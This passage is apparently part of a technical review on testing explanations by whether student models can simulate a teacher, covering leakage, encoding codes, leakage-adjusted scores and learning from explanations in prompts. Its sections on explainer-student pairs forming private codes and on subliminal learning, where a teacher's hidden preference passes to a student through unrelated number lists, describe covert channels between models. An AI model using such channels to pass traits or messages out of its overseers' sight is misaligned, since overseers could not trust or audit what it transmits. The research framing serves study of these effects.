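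Attention held up better. With 2,000 examples, averaging the teacher's attention over all its layers raised the ELECTRA students from 84.84% to 90.08%.

### More recent comparisons

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used students that learned to translate to compare eight attribution methods. They reported results in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The gains are much larger than when students see the attribution maps only during training, because these students had the maps at test time.

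When the maps came from Marian-MT, a small translation model, attention was again at or near the top. For German to English, maps from attention and from value zeroing each raised the student's score from about 26 to 46. Value zeroing blanks out one token's contribution inside the attention calculation and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. When the maps came from a larger model, mBART, value zeroing added 25.3 points and attention only 12.9.

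The team got those figures by multiplying the student's attention scores by the map. When they added the mBART attention maps to the scores instead, the student did 1.1 points worse than the control. They observed that mBART's attention puts high values on the last token of the source sentence, which gives the student little guidance about the other words. So a method that works well for one teacher can be much less useful for another that does the same task.

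Where the maps were applied in the student mattered even more. Almost all the gains came from changing how the student relates the words of the source sentence to each other. When the team used the same maps to change how the student attends to the source while translating, most of them lowered the score. Replacing this part of the student's attention with the teacher's attention map lowered the German to English score by 10 points. The team suspects that the map misleads the student once its translation differs from the fixed one the map corresponds to.

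Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate network to reproduce the attribution maps from the source sentence and its translation. The better this network could reproduce a method's three highest-scoring tokens, the more that method had helped the students. This might be because maps that follow the teacher's real behavior are more regular and so easier to reproduce, or because students do well with any regular map, accurate or not. The correlation can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

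*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested whether trained students and a language model given written explanations in its prompt agreed on which teachers' explanations helped most. They agreed most on step-by-step reasoning. The correlations were weak or negative for sentences built from feature attributions. Each correlation uses only six data points (three teachers, each scored two ways), so the exact values deserve little weight.

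### Students that can't learn from the explanations

*Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Teufel, Torresi and Friederich, 2023) tested more directly what a student needs to benefit from explanations. Graph neural networks take in graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation gives each node and edge an importance between 0 and 1. The researchers trained pairs of students from identical starting weights, one with explanations and one without. They repeated this 25 times, because the result of a single training run depends partly on luck, and took the median difference.

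Teufel and colleagues' students predict the true label, not a teacher's output, so a faithful explanation can get a bad score. Their artificial data set consists of 5,000 random graphs with colored nodes. Each graph contains either a red and yellow star, which makes its label "active", or a red and green ring, which makes it "inactive", as well as a blue shape unrelated to the label. Suppose a badly trained model relied on the blue shapes. A faithful explanation would highlight them, which would help a student trying to imitate that model but mislead one trying to predict the true label. Teufel and colleagues say that their score measures useful information about the task and is largely independent of faithfulness.

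Three kinds of student trained on 100 graphs each, with perfect explanations (the red shapes). A network called MEGAN, which produces its own explanations through attention, gained 12 percentage points. Two students built with an older framework, GNES, gained 2 points and 1 point, and neither gain was statistically significant.

The explanations were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the students. Teufel and colleagues measured how well each student's own explanations picked out the red shapes on new graphs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with explanations raised MEGAN's score for nodes from 0.64 to 0.94, but the GNES students' scores rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and from 0.59 to 0.61. The GNES students had hardly learned the explanations, so they could gain little from them. An experimenter who used only GNES students would have found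 no significant benefit from explanations that were correct by construction. Checking whether the student has learned to reproduce the explanations is therefore useful before drawing conclusions from a gain of zero.

A student can also be too capable to show much gain. The gain was largest with the smallest version of MEGAN, though that version's results varied a lot between runs. With the largest version, the gain was marginal because the control student was already almost perfect. More training data also reduced the gain, which disappeared at 500 graphs, when both students reached about 98%.

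### Noisy explanations and misleading ones

Teufel and colleagues also damaged the explanations in two ways. When they replaced importance values with random ones, the gain shrank towards zero and lost statistical significance at around 40% noise, but even pure noise did no harm. They think this is because the student can't learn to reproduce a random pattern, so the pattern doesn't carry over to the test. When they replaced the red shapes with the blue ones, the gain stayed significant when up to 20% of explanations were misleading, but from 80% upwards the students did significantly worse than the control. Students can learn the pattern that the blue shapes form, which draws them away from the right answer.

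This adds to the deletion test on film reviews, which only removed correct highlights. A score near zero can come from random explanations or from a mixture of helpful and misleading ones. A clearly negative score suggests the explanations are consistent and wrong for the student's task.

The same team then tested real molecules from a set in which one chemical group determines whether a molecule counts as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations). With 10 training molecules, highlighting that group raised accuracy by 13 points. Explanations from a trained MEGAN model added 12 points, those from the GNNExplainer method 9 and those from gradients 7. Random explanations added an insignificant 1 point.

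On a second data set, the students predicted how well molecules dissolve in water. As one explanation, Teufel and colleagues used the crude rule that carbon atoms lower solubility while oxygen and nitrogen atoms raise it. The students learned to reproduce this rule almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but their predictions did not improve significantly. Explanations from MEGAN were harder to reproduce (0.90) but did improve the predictions. An explanation therefore has to be learnable to help students, but learnable explanations don't always help.

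MEGAN's explanations did well on both data sets, but the students used to test them were also MEGAN networks, so this result has the same weakness as attention's lead among the BERT students. Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may suit that architecture in particular, and suggest comparing them with explanations from human experts. They also warn that the gain can be used to rank explanations only when every other setting stays the same.

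## Explanations that give away the answer

With test-time access, the student sees the explanation of the output it must predict. This can cause leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer without showing how the teacher reached it. Test-time access still seems natural, because people usually read an explanation alongside the decision it explains.

### A code with no reasons in it

Pruthi and colleagues describe a simple code that exploits the student's access to explanations at test time. The explanation highlights the first 10% of a review's tokens if the teacher classifies the review as positive, and the next 10% if it classifies the review as negative. In a review of 200 tokens, the highlights fall on tokens 1 to 20 or on tokens 21 to 40. A student that has learned the code can match the teacher on every review by checking whether the first token is highlighted, without reading the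 review.

These highlights depend only on the length of the review and the teacher's output. If two teachers gave the same outputs for different reasons, their explanations would be identical. The code works even for a teacher that has no reasons because it chooses each output by coin toss. A control student would match that teacher about half the time, so the explanations would produce a gain of 50 points.

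The usual precautions don't detect the code. It highlights the same number of tokens as any other method, in a format that people can read. Comparing it with a control student doesn't help either, because the code produces the largest possible gain.

### This answer or the next one

Pruthi and colleagues print a review in which the reviewer reports that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", disagrees with them, and ends with "this is one to see". If the teacher calls this review positive, highlighting the last phrase gives away the answer, just as the code does. But it also suggests that the teacher's rule gave more weight to the reviewer's own verdict than to the critics' complaints. A student that learned this would do better on other reviews that repeat a complaint in order to reject it, whereas the code wouldn't help the student with any other review.

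An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the answer, "exhaustion", but it also states a reason. They estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions like this one, and about 97% of the time when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

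It may seem odd that an explanation can add anything at all. A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same review, so the review already determines the output. In standard information theory, the explanation $E$ then provides no further information about the output $T(X)$ to anyone who has the review $X$:

$$I(E;T(X)\mid X)=0$$

A student with unlimited data and computing power could work out the teacher's rule and would never need an explanation, whether a good one, a bad one or the worked code. Explanations can help real students only because their data and networks are limited.

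Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that takes such limits into account. They choose a family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all networks of a certain design, and consider only what the best predictor in that family can extract. For explanations, this gives

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to T(X)\mid X)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(T(X)\mid X)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T(X)\mid X,E)$$

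where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family, measured as the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct output. Usable information can be positive even when the ordinary kind is zero. The family limits what the student can compute. A small sample limits it further, because the student still has to find a good predictor from the examples it has.

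Suppose the best predictor gives the teacher's actual output a probability of 0.9 on every review. Its uncertainty is then about 0.15 bits per review. The worked code reduces this to zero, so it provides about 0.15 bits of usable information. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so under test-time access even an honest explanation can at best tie with the code.

Usable information therefore explains how explanations can help, but it doesn't distinguish explanations that give the teacher's reasons from those that encode its answer. The formula covers only the teacher's output on the review being explained. To find out whether a student has learned the teacher's rule, an experimenter has to test the student on other reviews.

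### The explanation game

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication between two players. An explainer reads a text and the teacher's output, then sends a short message to a student. The student sees only the message and has to guess the output. Their score is the communication success rate:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[T(x_n)=S(E(x_n,T(x_n)))\big]$$

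Here $E(\ldots)$ is the message and $S(\ldots)$ is the student's guess. The message is a bag of words, meaning a set of words from the text without their order or position. The student is a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word. On IMDb reviews with ten-word messages, the student matched the teacher 67.3% of the time when the words were random, 86.3% when a gradient method chose them and 93.1% when they were the words with the most attention.

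Pruthi and colleagues' trivial highlights wouldn't get a perfect score in the game as Treviso and Martins set it up, although Pruthi and colleagues write that they would. The bag of words doesn't record position, so the student can't tell whether the words came from the first tenth of the review or the second. But Pruthi and colleagues also mention a code that does work here, sending a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Most reviews contain both marks, and a linear student can read the code with one weight for each.

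Such a code can arise in training without anyone designing it. Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a student together, so that the explainer learned to choose whatever words made the student succeed. They recognised that the pair might settle on punctuation or stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). To guard against this, they banned 127 stop words from the messages, penalised the explainer when its internal representation of a text differed from the teacher's, and hid the teacher's output from the explainer most of the time.

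None of the three fully prevents a code. The pair could use "film" for positive and "movie" for negative, since neither is a stop word. An explainer can match the teacher's internal representation and still select words as signals. Hiding the output doesn't prevent a code because the explainer has the whole review and can predict the output fairly well from it.

Treviso and Martins varied how often the explainer saw the teacher's output and measured the entropy of the chosen words, which is low when the same few words keep coming up. These are their results for IMDb:

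| Explainer sees the teacher's output | Success rate | Entropy of chosen words |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.0% | 6.16 |
| 20% of the time | 98.5% | 6.05 |
| 50% of the time | 99.7% | 5.63 |
| Always | 99.9% | 3.72 |

The explainers that Treviso and Martins had not trained for the game all had an entropy above 9. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 3.72 corresponds to about 13 words used equally often, and the top-attention explainer's 9.38 corresponds to more than 600. Communication was almost perfect when the vocabulary was smallest, and Treviso and Martins conclude that the success rate doesn't capture the quality of an explanation.

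Even when an explainer uses a small vocabulary, the words may still be meaningful. Treviso and Martins point out that film reviews are long and often repeat words like "good" and "bad", which are strongly linked to one label. An explainer could send "bad" whenever the teacher's output is negative and the word occurs in the review, even if the teacher based its decision on something else. People would understand this message too. When two annotators guessed the teacher's output from the jointly trained explainer's words, they were right 96.8% of the time, more often than with any other explainer.

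The result was very different for pairs of sentences, where the teacher decides whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The jointly trained student matched the teacher 93.5% of the time, but people who saw the same words matched it only 58% of the time. With the other automatic explainers, people matched the teacher 66% to 79% of the time. This pattern would be expected if the explainer and the student had developed a private code. But the entropy of the words was 9.81, which is normal for this task, so a check for repeated words would have found nothing wrong.

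### Correcting the score for leakage

Hase and colleagues let the student see explanations at test time and try to correct for leakage afterwards. Their student is T5, a language model from 2019, which they train to predict the teacher's output in three ways: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. For each example $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if it makes no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, averages $d_i$ separately over the $n_0$ non-leaking and $n_1$ leaking examples, then gives the two groups equal weight:

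$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}}d_i+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}}d_i\right)$$

Correcting for leakage can greatly change how sets of explanations compare. On the sentence-pair task, the student reached 99.97% accuracy with explanations from one model and 98.36% with explanations written by people, but the two sets had almost the same LAS, about 4.3 points. With another model's explanations, the student's accuracy was 93.7% but the LAS was −15.8, largely because the explanations that didn't leak the answer misled the student.

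But LAS is undefined for the worked code because every explanation leaks, which leaves the non-leaking group empty, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. If all explanations but one leaked, the score would depend on that one example, though they say it would be high. Suppose the student is right 90% of the time from the input alone and always right with the code. The leaking group then averages 10 points. The single non-leaking example has a value of 100, 0 or −100 points and counts for as much as all the others together, so the LAS is 55, 5 or −45.

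A more basic problem is that all 10 points in the leaking group come from the code. Putting leaking explanations in their own group doesn't remove the benefit of the leak within that group. Hase and colleagues also tried dividing explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage, which typically changed their results by less than a point. More levels wouldn't help here, because the code would put every explanation in the top one.

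Real explanations can come close to this extreme. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, and T5 wasn't very good at identifying them. Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 examples. They could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

Applying LAS to highlights raises another difficulty, because Hase and colleagues designed it for written rationales. If "the explanation alone" includes the positions of the highlights, T5 could read the worked code, and the explanation would count as leaking. If it means only the highlighted words, T5 usually couldn't read the code, so many of the explanations would count as non-leaking and get full credit for the answers they gave away.

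### Judging the words without the choice of words

The code in the worked example conveys the answer through which words it highlights, and what those words mean hardly matters. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses this to detect such codes. The paper shows that when a network that selects features is trained together with the predictor that reads them, the selection can encode the prediction. Its remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate predictor trained on inputs with random parts hidden. Because the hiding is random, EVAL-X doesn't learn to treat the selection as a clue. Given the first 20 tokens of a review, it would have to base its prediction on the content of those tokens, so the code in the worked example would score poorly.

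The code doesn't improve sufficiency or comprehensiveness, the two erasure-based scores, for a similar reason: both test the teacher, which never learned the code. Pruthi and colleagues computed both scores for their trivial highlights and got the same results as for random highlights.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the distinction into a definition. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the output, even for someone who already knows the values of those features. By this definition, encoding doesn't require a deliberate code. For example, a teacher might follow a review's opening verdict when a professional critic wrote it and the closing verdict when an amateur did. Half the reviews are by critics, and the two verdicts are independent and equally likely to be good or bad.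 The explanation highlights whichever verdict the teacher followed. Someone who knew only that the opening verdict was good would predict "positive" and be right 75% of the time. Someone who also knew that the explanation had selected this verdict would always be right. The highlight correctly shows which verdict the teacher followed, but it leaves out the reviewer's profession, which the choice of verdict indirectly reveals.

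Puli and colleagues prove that several existing scores, including EVAL-X, can rank an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode. They propose a score that ranks the two correctly. When they used it on explanations a language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews, it detected encoding even though the model had been prompted to avoid it.

Written rationales need a different approach because they aren't limited to words from the input. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) compares each rationale with an empty one that merely combines the question and the answer into a statement. The score is the amount of usable information the real rationale adds to the empty one. A written version of the worked code, such as "the answer is positive", would score about zero. But so would a good reason if the predictor could always read the answer from the empty rationale, so a reason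 can raise the score only when the empty rationale leaves the predictor less than certain.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to find and neutralise the parts of a rationale that leak the label. They use a small model to find the words that make the label easy to guess. They then produce versions of the rationale with those words replaced, and train the evaluating model to rely on what stays useful across all the versions. For example, "The answer is positive" would lose "positive", its only informative word. A subtler code could survive if the small model missed it.

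### Removing the explanation from the test

All these repairs try to measure the leak or filter it out, whereas showing the student explanations only during training prevents it. The student may learn perfectly from 2,000 training reviews how the highlights encode the answer, but the test reviews have no highlights to decode. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, students trained with trivial highlights usually did no better than the control student, and often did worse.

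Counterfactual simulation can have a similar effect while still letting students see the explanation. If both students already know the teacher's output on the original review, an explanation that only encodes that output gives neither an advantage in predicting the output on the edited review. An explanation could still give away that second output if its writer knew the edit in advance.

Train-only access also changes what the test measures. A person who reads an explanation of a loan refusal wants to understand that refusal, and an explanation could help with this without teaching anything about other applicants. Train-only access doesn't measure that help. Test-time access doesn't measure it well either, because it tests how well the student can guess the decision, which the person already knows.

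### Whether highlights add information

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2025), Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein give students highlights at test time. They acknowledge that written explanations can leak the answer, but argue that highlights "do not contain additional information". The teachers are BERT and BART models that judge pairs of sentences or check a claim against evidence, and the students have the same design as their teachers. To highlight the important words, the researchers put angle brackets around each one and add its rank. In another version, they append the important words to the end of the input in order of rank.

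The argument is correct if it means that highlights contain only words from the input. But that is also true of the worked code, which reveals every answer. The student reads the answer from the marks, which are not in the original input. The rank numbers alone would be enough, because ten highlighted words can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders and a code for these tasks needs only three of them. An explainer could therefore highlight exactly the words that the teacher relied on and still hide the answer in their ranking.

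The argument is also correct under standard information theory if a fixed calculation produces the highlights from the input and the teacher. But the same is true of written explanations, which the study contrasts with highlights, if the language model that writes them always gives the same response to the same input. Neither reading gives a reason to trust highlights more than written explanations. The argument would work if highlights added no usable information, but in the study they raised students' F1 scores by up to 7.9 points.

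The 7.9 points are very unlikely to have come from a deliberate code or one that grew out of joint training. The study uses Shapley values (which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words), attention and integrated gradients, and nobody adjusted the formulas behind these methods to help the students.

Ordinary methods can still give away the answer by accident. A method that scores how much each word supports the teacher's chosen output will tend to highlight "one to see" in a mixed review that the teacher called positive, and "dreadfully boring" if the teacher called it negative. A student could then base its guess on the highlighted phrase and ignore the rest. The amount of highlighting might also be a clue. Pruthi and colleagues' 10% rule prevents this, but in the 2025 study the number of highlights depends on the phrases that one of the methods finds in each input.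 If contradictory sentences tended to produce longer phrases, a student could learn to guess the teacher's answer from the length.

In the study's main comparison, highlighted pairs of phrases helped students more than single words or pairs of words in 9 of 12 cases. The researchers credit the context and coherence that phrases provide, but phrases may also give away more of the answer. The study measures the gain against a student without explanations, and this comparison can't show whether phrases help by adding context and coherence or by giving away the answer.

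One easy check would be to replace every word with a blank, keep the marks, and train a student on what is left. On the worked code, this student would still score 100%. If, on real highlights, it did better than always guessing the teacher's most common output, the marks themselves would be leaking the answer. If it didn't, the highlights could still leak the answer through the words they select, as in the mixed review. Repeating the comparison with train-only access would avoid both kinds of leak and show whether phrases still do better when the student is tested without highlights.

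## What can still go wrong when explanations are hidden at test time

When students see explanations only during training, highlights that just encode the teacher's answer no longer help most students, and they can make a student worse at matching the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues gave such highlights to a BERT-base student through attention regularisation. With 1,000 examples, the student matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, against 91.5% for the control student. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 88.3% and 92.6%.

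The damage probably comes from the highlights always falling in the first fifth of the review. To satisfy the attention penalty completely, the student would have to work out the teacher's output in its lower layers, then use it to direct its last layer's attention to either the first or the second tenth of the review. It can more easily satisfy most of the penalty by spreading its attention evenly over the first fifth of every review, which cuts the KL term from about 2.3 to 0.7 whatever the teacher's output was. But that leaves little direct attention for the rest of the review, including any verdict at the end.

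Random highlights are spread across the review, so they don't draw the student towards any one part of it. The table shows the simulation gains for both kinds of empty highlight, in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure for the smaller sample, then the larger. The sample sizes are 1,000 and 2,000 examples for attention regularisation, and 4,000 and 8,000 for multitask learning.

| Student | Learning method | Random highlights | Trivial highlights |
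|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Attention regularisation | −0.9, −0.2 | −8.7, −4.3 |
| BERT-large | Attention regularisation | −0.2, +0.1 | −2.3, −0.3 |
| BiLSTM with attention | Attention regularisation | 0.0, +0.1 | −10.2, −9.7 |
| BERT-base | Multitask learning | +0.5, −0.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| BERT-large | Multitask learning | +0.6, −0.1 | −0.6, +0.2 |
| BiLSTM with attention | Multitask learning | +0.2, 0.0 | −0.3, −0.3 |
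| Plain BiLSTM | Multitask learning | +4.7, +1.3 | +6.3, +0.6 |

### Gains without content

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not outperform the control, and that this confirms their test is robust to this kind of gaming. But trivial explanations do outperform the control in the last row of the table. With 4,000 examples, the plain BiLSTM reached 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with trivial ones and 78.1% with the teacher's attention. So random highlights produced two-thirds of the gain from attention, and trivial ones nine-tenths. The trivial highlights also beat LIME, DeepLIFT and both simple gradient methods.

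For this student and sample size, the published table marks all seven real methods as significantly better than the control, but not the random or trivial highlights. This is hard to reconcile with the scores, because DeepLIFT's gain of 3.7 points is marked as significant while the trivial highlights' gain of 6.3 is not. Pruthi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They did test the empty highlights for significance, since they mark some of those results as significant for other students.

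Even if the marks are right, they don't show that attention helped the BiLSTM more than random highlights did, because each was tested only against the control student. If each gain had a margin of error of 5 points, attention's gain of 7.0 would be significant and the random highlights' gain of 4.7 would not, but the 2.3-point difference between them could easily be chance.

One possible reason random highlights helped is regularisation, since having to predict highlights as well may keep the student from memorising individual reviews. The plain BiLSTM would have the most to gain from this because it was very short of data. Doubling its examples raised the control student from 71.1% to 85.1% and cut the gain from random highlights to 1.3 points, as we would expect if regularisation were the cause. However, no experiment tested this, and the control student at 4,000 examples may just have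 had an unlucky training run, which would make every kind of highlight look helpful.

The trivial highlights may also have helped by giving the student more practice at its main task. To predict whether they fall on the first or second tenth of a review, the student has to predict the teacher's output. The extra task therefore repeats the main one at dozens of positions in the text, although it contains no information about the teacher's reasons.

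All these causes inflate the gain over a control student that has no extra task. A better comparison is with a student $S_R$ that learns in the same way from random explanations:

$$\text{gain over random}=A(S_E,T)-A(S_R,T)$$

With attention explanations, the BiLSTM's gain at 4,000 examples falls from 7.0 points to 2.3. For the BERT-base student trained with attention regularisation on 2,000 examples, the gain rises from 2.6 to 2.8. So the BiLSTM no longer appears to learn far more from the teacher's attention than BERT does. With DeepLIFT explanations, the BiLSTM's gain becomes a loss of 1.0 point.

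For any one student, changing the baseline shifts every method's gain by the same amount, so the methods stay in the same order. But it changes whether a method appears to help, and by how much. The baseline also matters when experimenters average gains over several students, because a student that benefits from any extra task would dominate the average if the baseline didn't account for that benefit.

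Random highlights are also an imperfect baseline. Students can't learn to reproduce a random pattern, as Teufel and colleagues found with graphs, but they can learn the patterns in real highlights. Trivial highlights can be learned but are uninformative, so a cautious experimenter would require an explanation to beat both baselines. At 4,000 examples, attention beats the trivial highlights on the BiLSTM by only 0.7 points.

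### Explanations that suit the student

One worry is that attention explanations suit students trained to copy attention. Pruthi and colleagues respond by pointing to the plain BiLSTM student, which has no attention but still benefited from these explanations. At 4,000 examples this is weak evidence, because trivial highlights helped that student almost as much. The evidence is stronger at 8,000 examples, where the student reached 88.3% with attention explanations, 86.4% with random highlights and 85.7% with trivial ones.

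The BiLSTM student with attention is a better test. If attention regularisation favoured attention explanations in general, they should have ranked first with this student too, but with 2,000 examples they ranked below integrated gradients and layer conductance. Attention's lead with the BERT students is therefore more likely due to those students' resemblance to their BERT teacher than to the learning method.

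### Comparing highlights with sentences

The 10% rule puts the same limit on how much information each method can pass to the student. There are more than $10^{27}$ ways to highlight 20 tokens in a 200-token review, so the limit for such a review is about 90 bits. Random highlights use all 90 bits but carry no information about the teacher. The test measures how much of what a method passes on is useful.

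The rule of fixing the share of highlighted tokens doesn't extend to written rationales, because they don't highlight tokens. If each word could be any of 10,000, a 20-word rationale could carry about 266 bits. Real sentences carry far fewer because their words are partly predictable, but nobody knows how many words would carry as much information as 20 highlights. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two formats would require comparable amounts of information and new ways for student models to learn.

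A difference in gain between highlights and rationales could come from how the student learns from each format. A student can learn from highlights through its attention, but it has to learn from a rationale by reading or writing it. A control with uninformative explanations in each format would help. For rationales, the experimenter could attach each one to the wrong review and train another student on the mismatched pairs. The gain over that student would exclude any benefit from the extra writing practice, but the two formats would still differ in how well students can learn from them.

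### Copying the teacher's weights

Hiding explanations at test time doesn't help if an explanation lists the teacher's weights, because the student would already have copied the teacher during training. Pruthi and colleagues note that such a list could be a reasonable explanation of a very simple model, such as a linear one with a few parameters. For larger teachers, they rely on explanations in readable formats and on students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

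Highlights are too small to transmit BERT-base. At 90 bits a review, 2,000 reviews carry about 180,000 bits, roughly a ten-thousandth of what its 110 million weights need at 16 bits each. But 180,000 bits could hold a 16-bit weight for each of 11,000 words, and a simple model of that size might imitate a sentiment classifier quite well. A readable format therefore doesn't rule out transmitting a smaller model. The student would still have to decode the message, which is a more important obstacle than size because ordinary training doesn't teach it to read highlights as numbers.

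The protection from different architectures depends on which students an experimenter includes. BERT-base was both the teacher and one of the four students.

### Learning from unrelated data

Later work on language models showed that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher without a decoder, from data with no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The experimenter instructs a teacher to love owls, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and discards any reply that contains anything else. A student that starts from the same base model then trains on the numbers, without the instruction. After training, the student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

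Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training never used. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained to match only those three extra outputs classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) stress that the student in this kind of experiment sees no real images or labels; it can train on random noise.

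This works because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers. Learning to classify digits changes the teacher's inner layers, which also changes its extra outputs. If the student starts from the same weights, matching the extra outputs pushes its own inner layers in a similar direction. Li and colleagues derive this for an idealised case in which teacher and student each take one small training step. The change in the student's digit outputs is then approximately

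$$\Delta z\approx c\,MM^{\top}g$$

where $g$ is the direction that reduces the teacher's error on the digit, $c$ is a positive number set by the step sizes, and $M$ describes how the digit outputs and extra outputs are linked through the inner layers. Since $g^{\top}MM^{\top}g=\|M^{\top}g\|^2$ can't be negative, the step never moves the student away from the right answer, to this approximation. With different starting weights, two unrelated matrices would take the place of $M$ and $M^{\top}$, and the guarantee would disappear.

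Subliminal learning between language models also depends strongly on a shared base model. In the original experiments, the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. It compared students trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control student did. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14% did. Among these students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 points for the same model and 2.5 points across architectures. However, when students learned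 from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, sharing a model brought no consistent advantage.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Feng and colleagues found a similar result with 25,800 lists of numbers. The student named the cat, its teacher's favourite, only 3% of the time after full training, compared with 87% with the smallest adapter. But with 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly.

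A student can also acquire skills in this way, which is closer to what an explanation test measures. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers stayed at 26.6%. In a second version, the student reached 59.8%. They also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function, and a student partly learned it from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's word probabilities. When it trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

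None of these papers discusses tests of explanations, so applying their findings to such tests is an inference. The risk seems greatest when a language model writes rationales for its own decisions and the student starts from the same base model. The student might then imitate the teacher better because of patterns in the teacher's wording, even if the rationales were false. Hiding the rationales at test time wouldn't prevent this, because training would already have changed the student's weights. The control student offers only partial protection, since it learns from the teacher's one-word labels, which carry much less of the teacher's style than a paragraph does.

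Highlights are probably safer, because a formula selects them and they carry little information. The film-review results show no sign that explanations help more when the student and teacher share starting weights. With 2,000 examples and attention regularisation, the teacher's attention helped BERT-base and BERT-large almost equally, although only BERT-base could have shared the teacher's starting weights.

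For rationales, an experimenter could use students from a different model family, or have another model paraphrase the rationales before training. If the gain remained, it would more likely come from what the rationales mean. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal, but a paraphrase that kept the teacher's most frequent words might preserve some of it. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained.

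## Language models as students taught in the prompt

An LLM simulator is given a single prompt containing some inputs, the teacher's outputs, the explanations, and the new inputs whose outputs it has to predict. The control student is the same model with the same prompt, minus the explanations. Because the simulator's weights never change, training can't pass a teacher's hidden traits on to it.

Teaching the student in the prompt makes the test very cheap because it requires no training run. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini on more than 23,000 prompts for about $7, roughly what Hase and Bansal paid one undergraduate for half an hour. Each prompt contained at most 20 worked examples, close to the 16 that Hase and Bansal's participants studied and far fewer than the hundreds or thousands needed to train a student model.

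A simulator can also read any explanation written as text, including highlights, rationales and lists of concepts, whereas trained students need a separate learning method for each format, such as an attention penalty for highlights. But the experimenter first has to turn any numbers in the explanation into text, which loses information. Poché and colleagues reduced the importance of each concept to one of four signs, from "−−" to "++", because language models compare numbers poorly. In their preliminary trials, the signs worked better than numbers or words like "high" and "low".

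The biggest change is in what the student already knows about the task, or its task prior. A BiLSTM has to learn what a favourable review looks like from the teacher's outputs, while GPT-4 can judge a review before seeing any of them. GPT-4 may therefore match the teacher well without explanations and gain little from them. It may also use an explanation to solve the task better, and then match the teacher more often only because the teacher is usually right.

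### Ten explained examples

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, used questions that have no right answer. It avoided subjects like calculus, where an explanation that simply taught calculus would help a student predict any competent model. Its yes-or-no questions cover twelve topics related to AI safety, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The teachers were two small models, a three-billion-parameter version of Flan-Alpaca and the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna. The student, GPT-4, had to predict each teacher's probability of answering yes.

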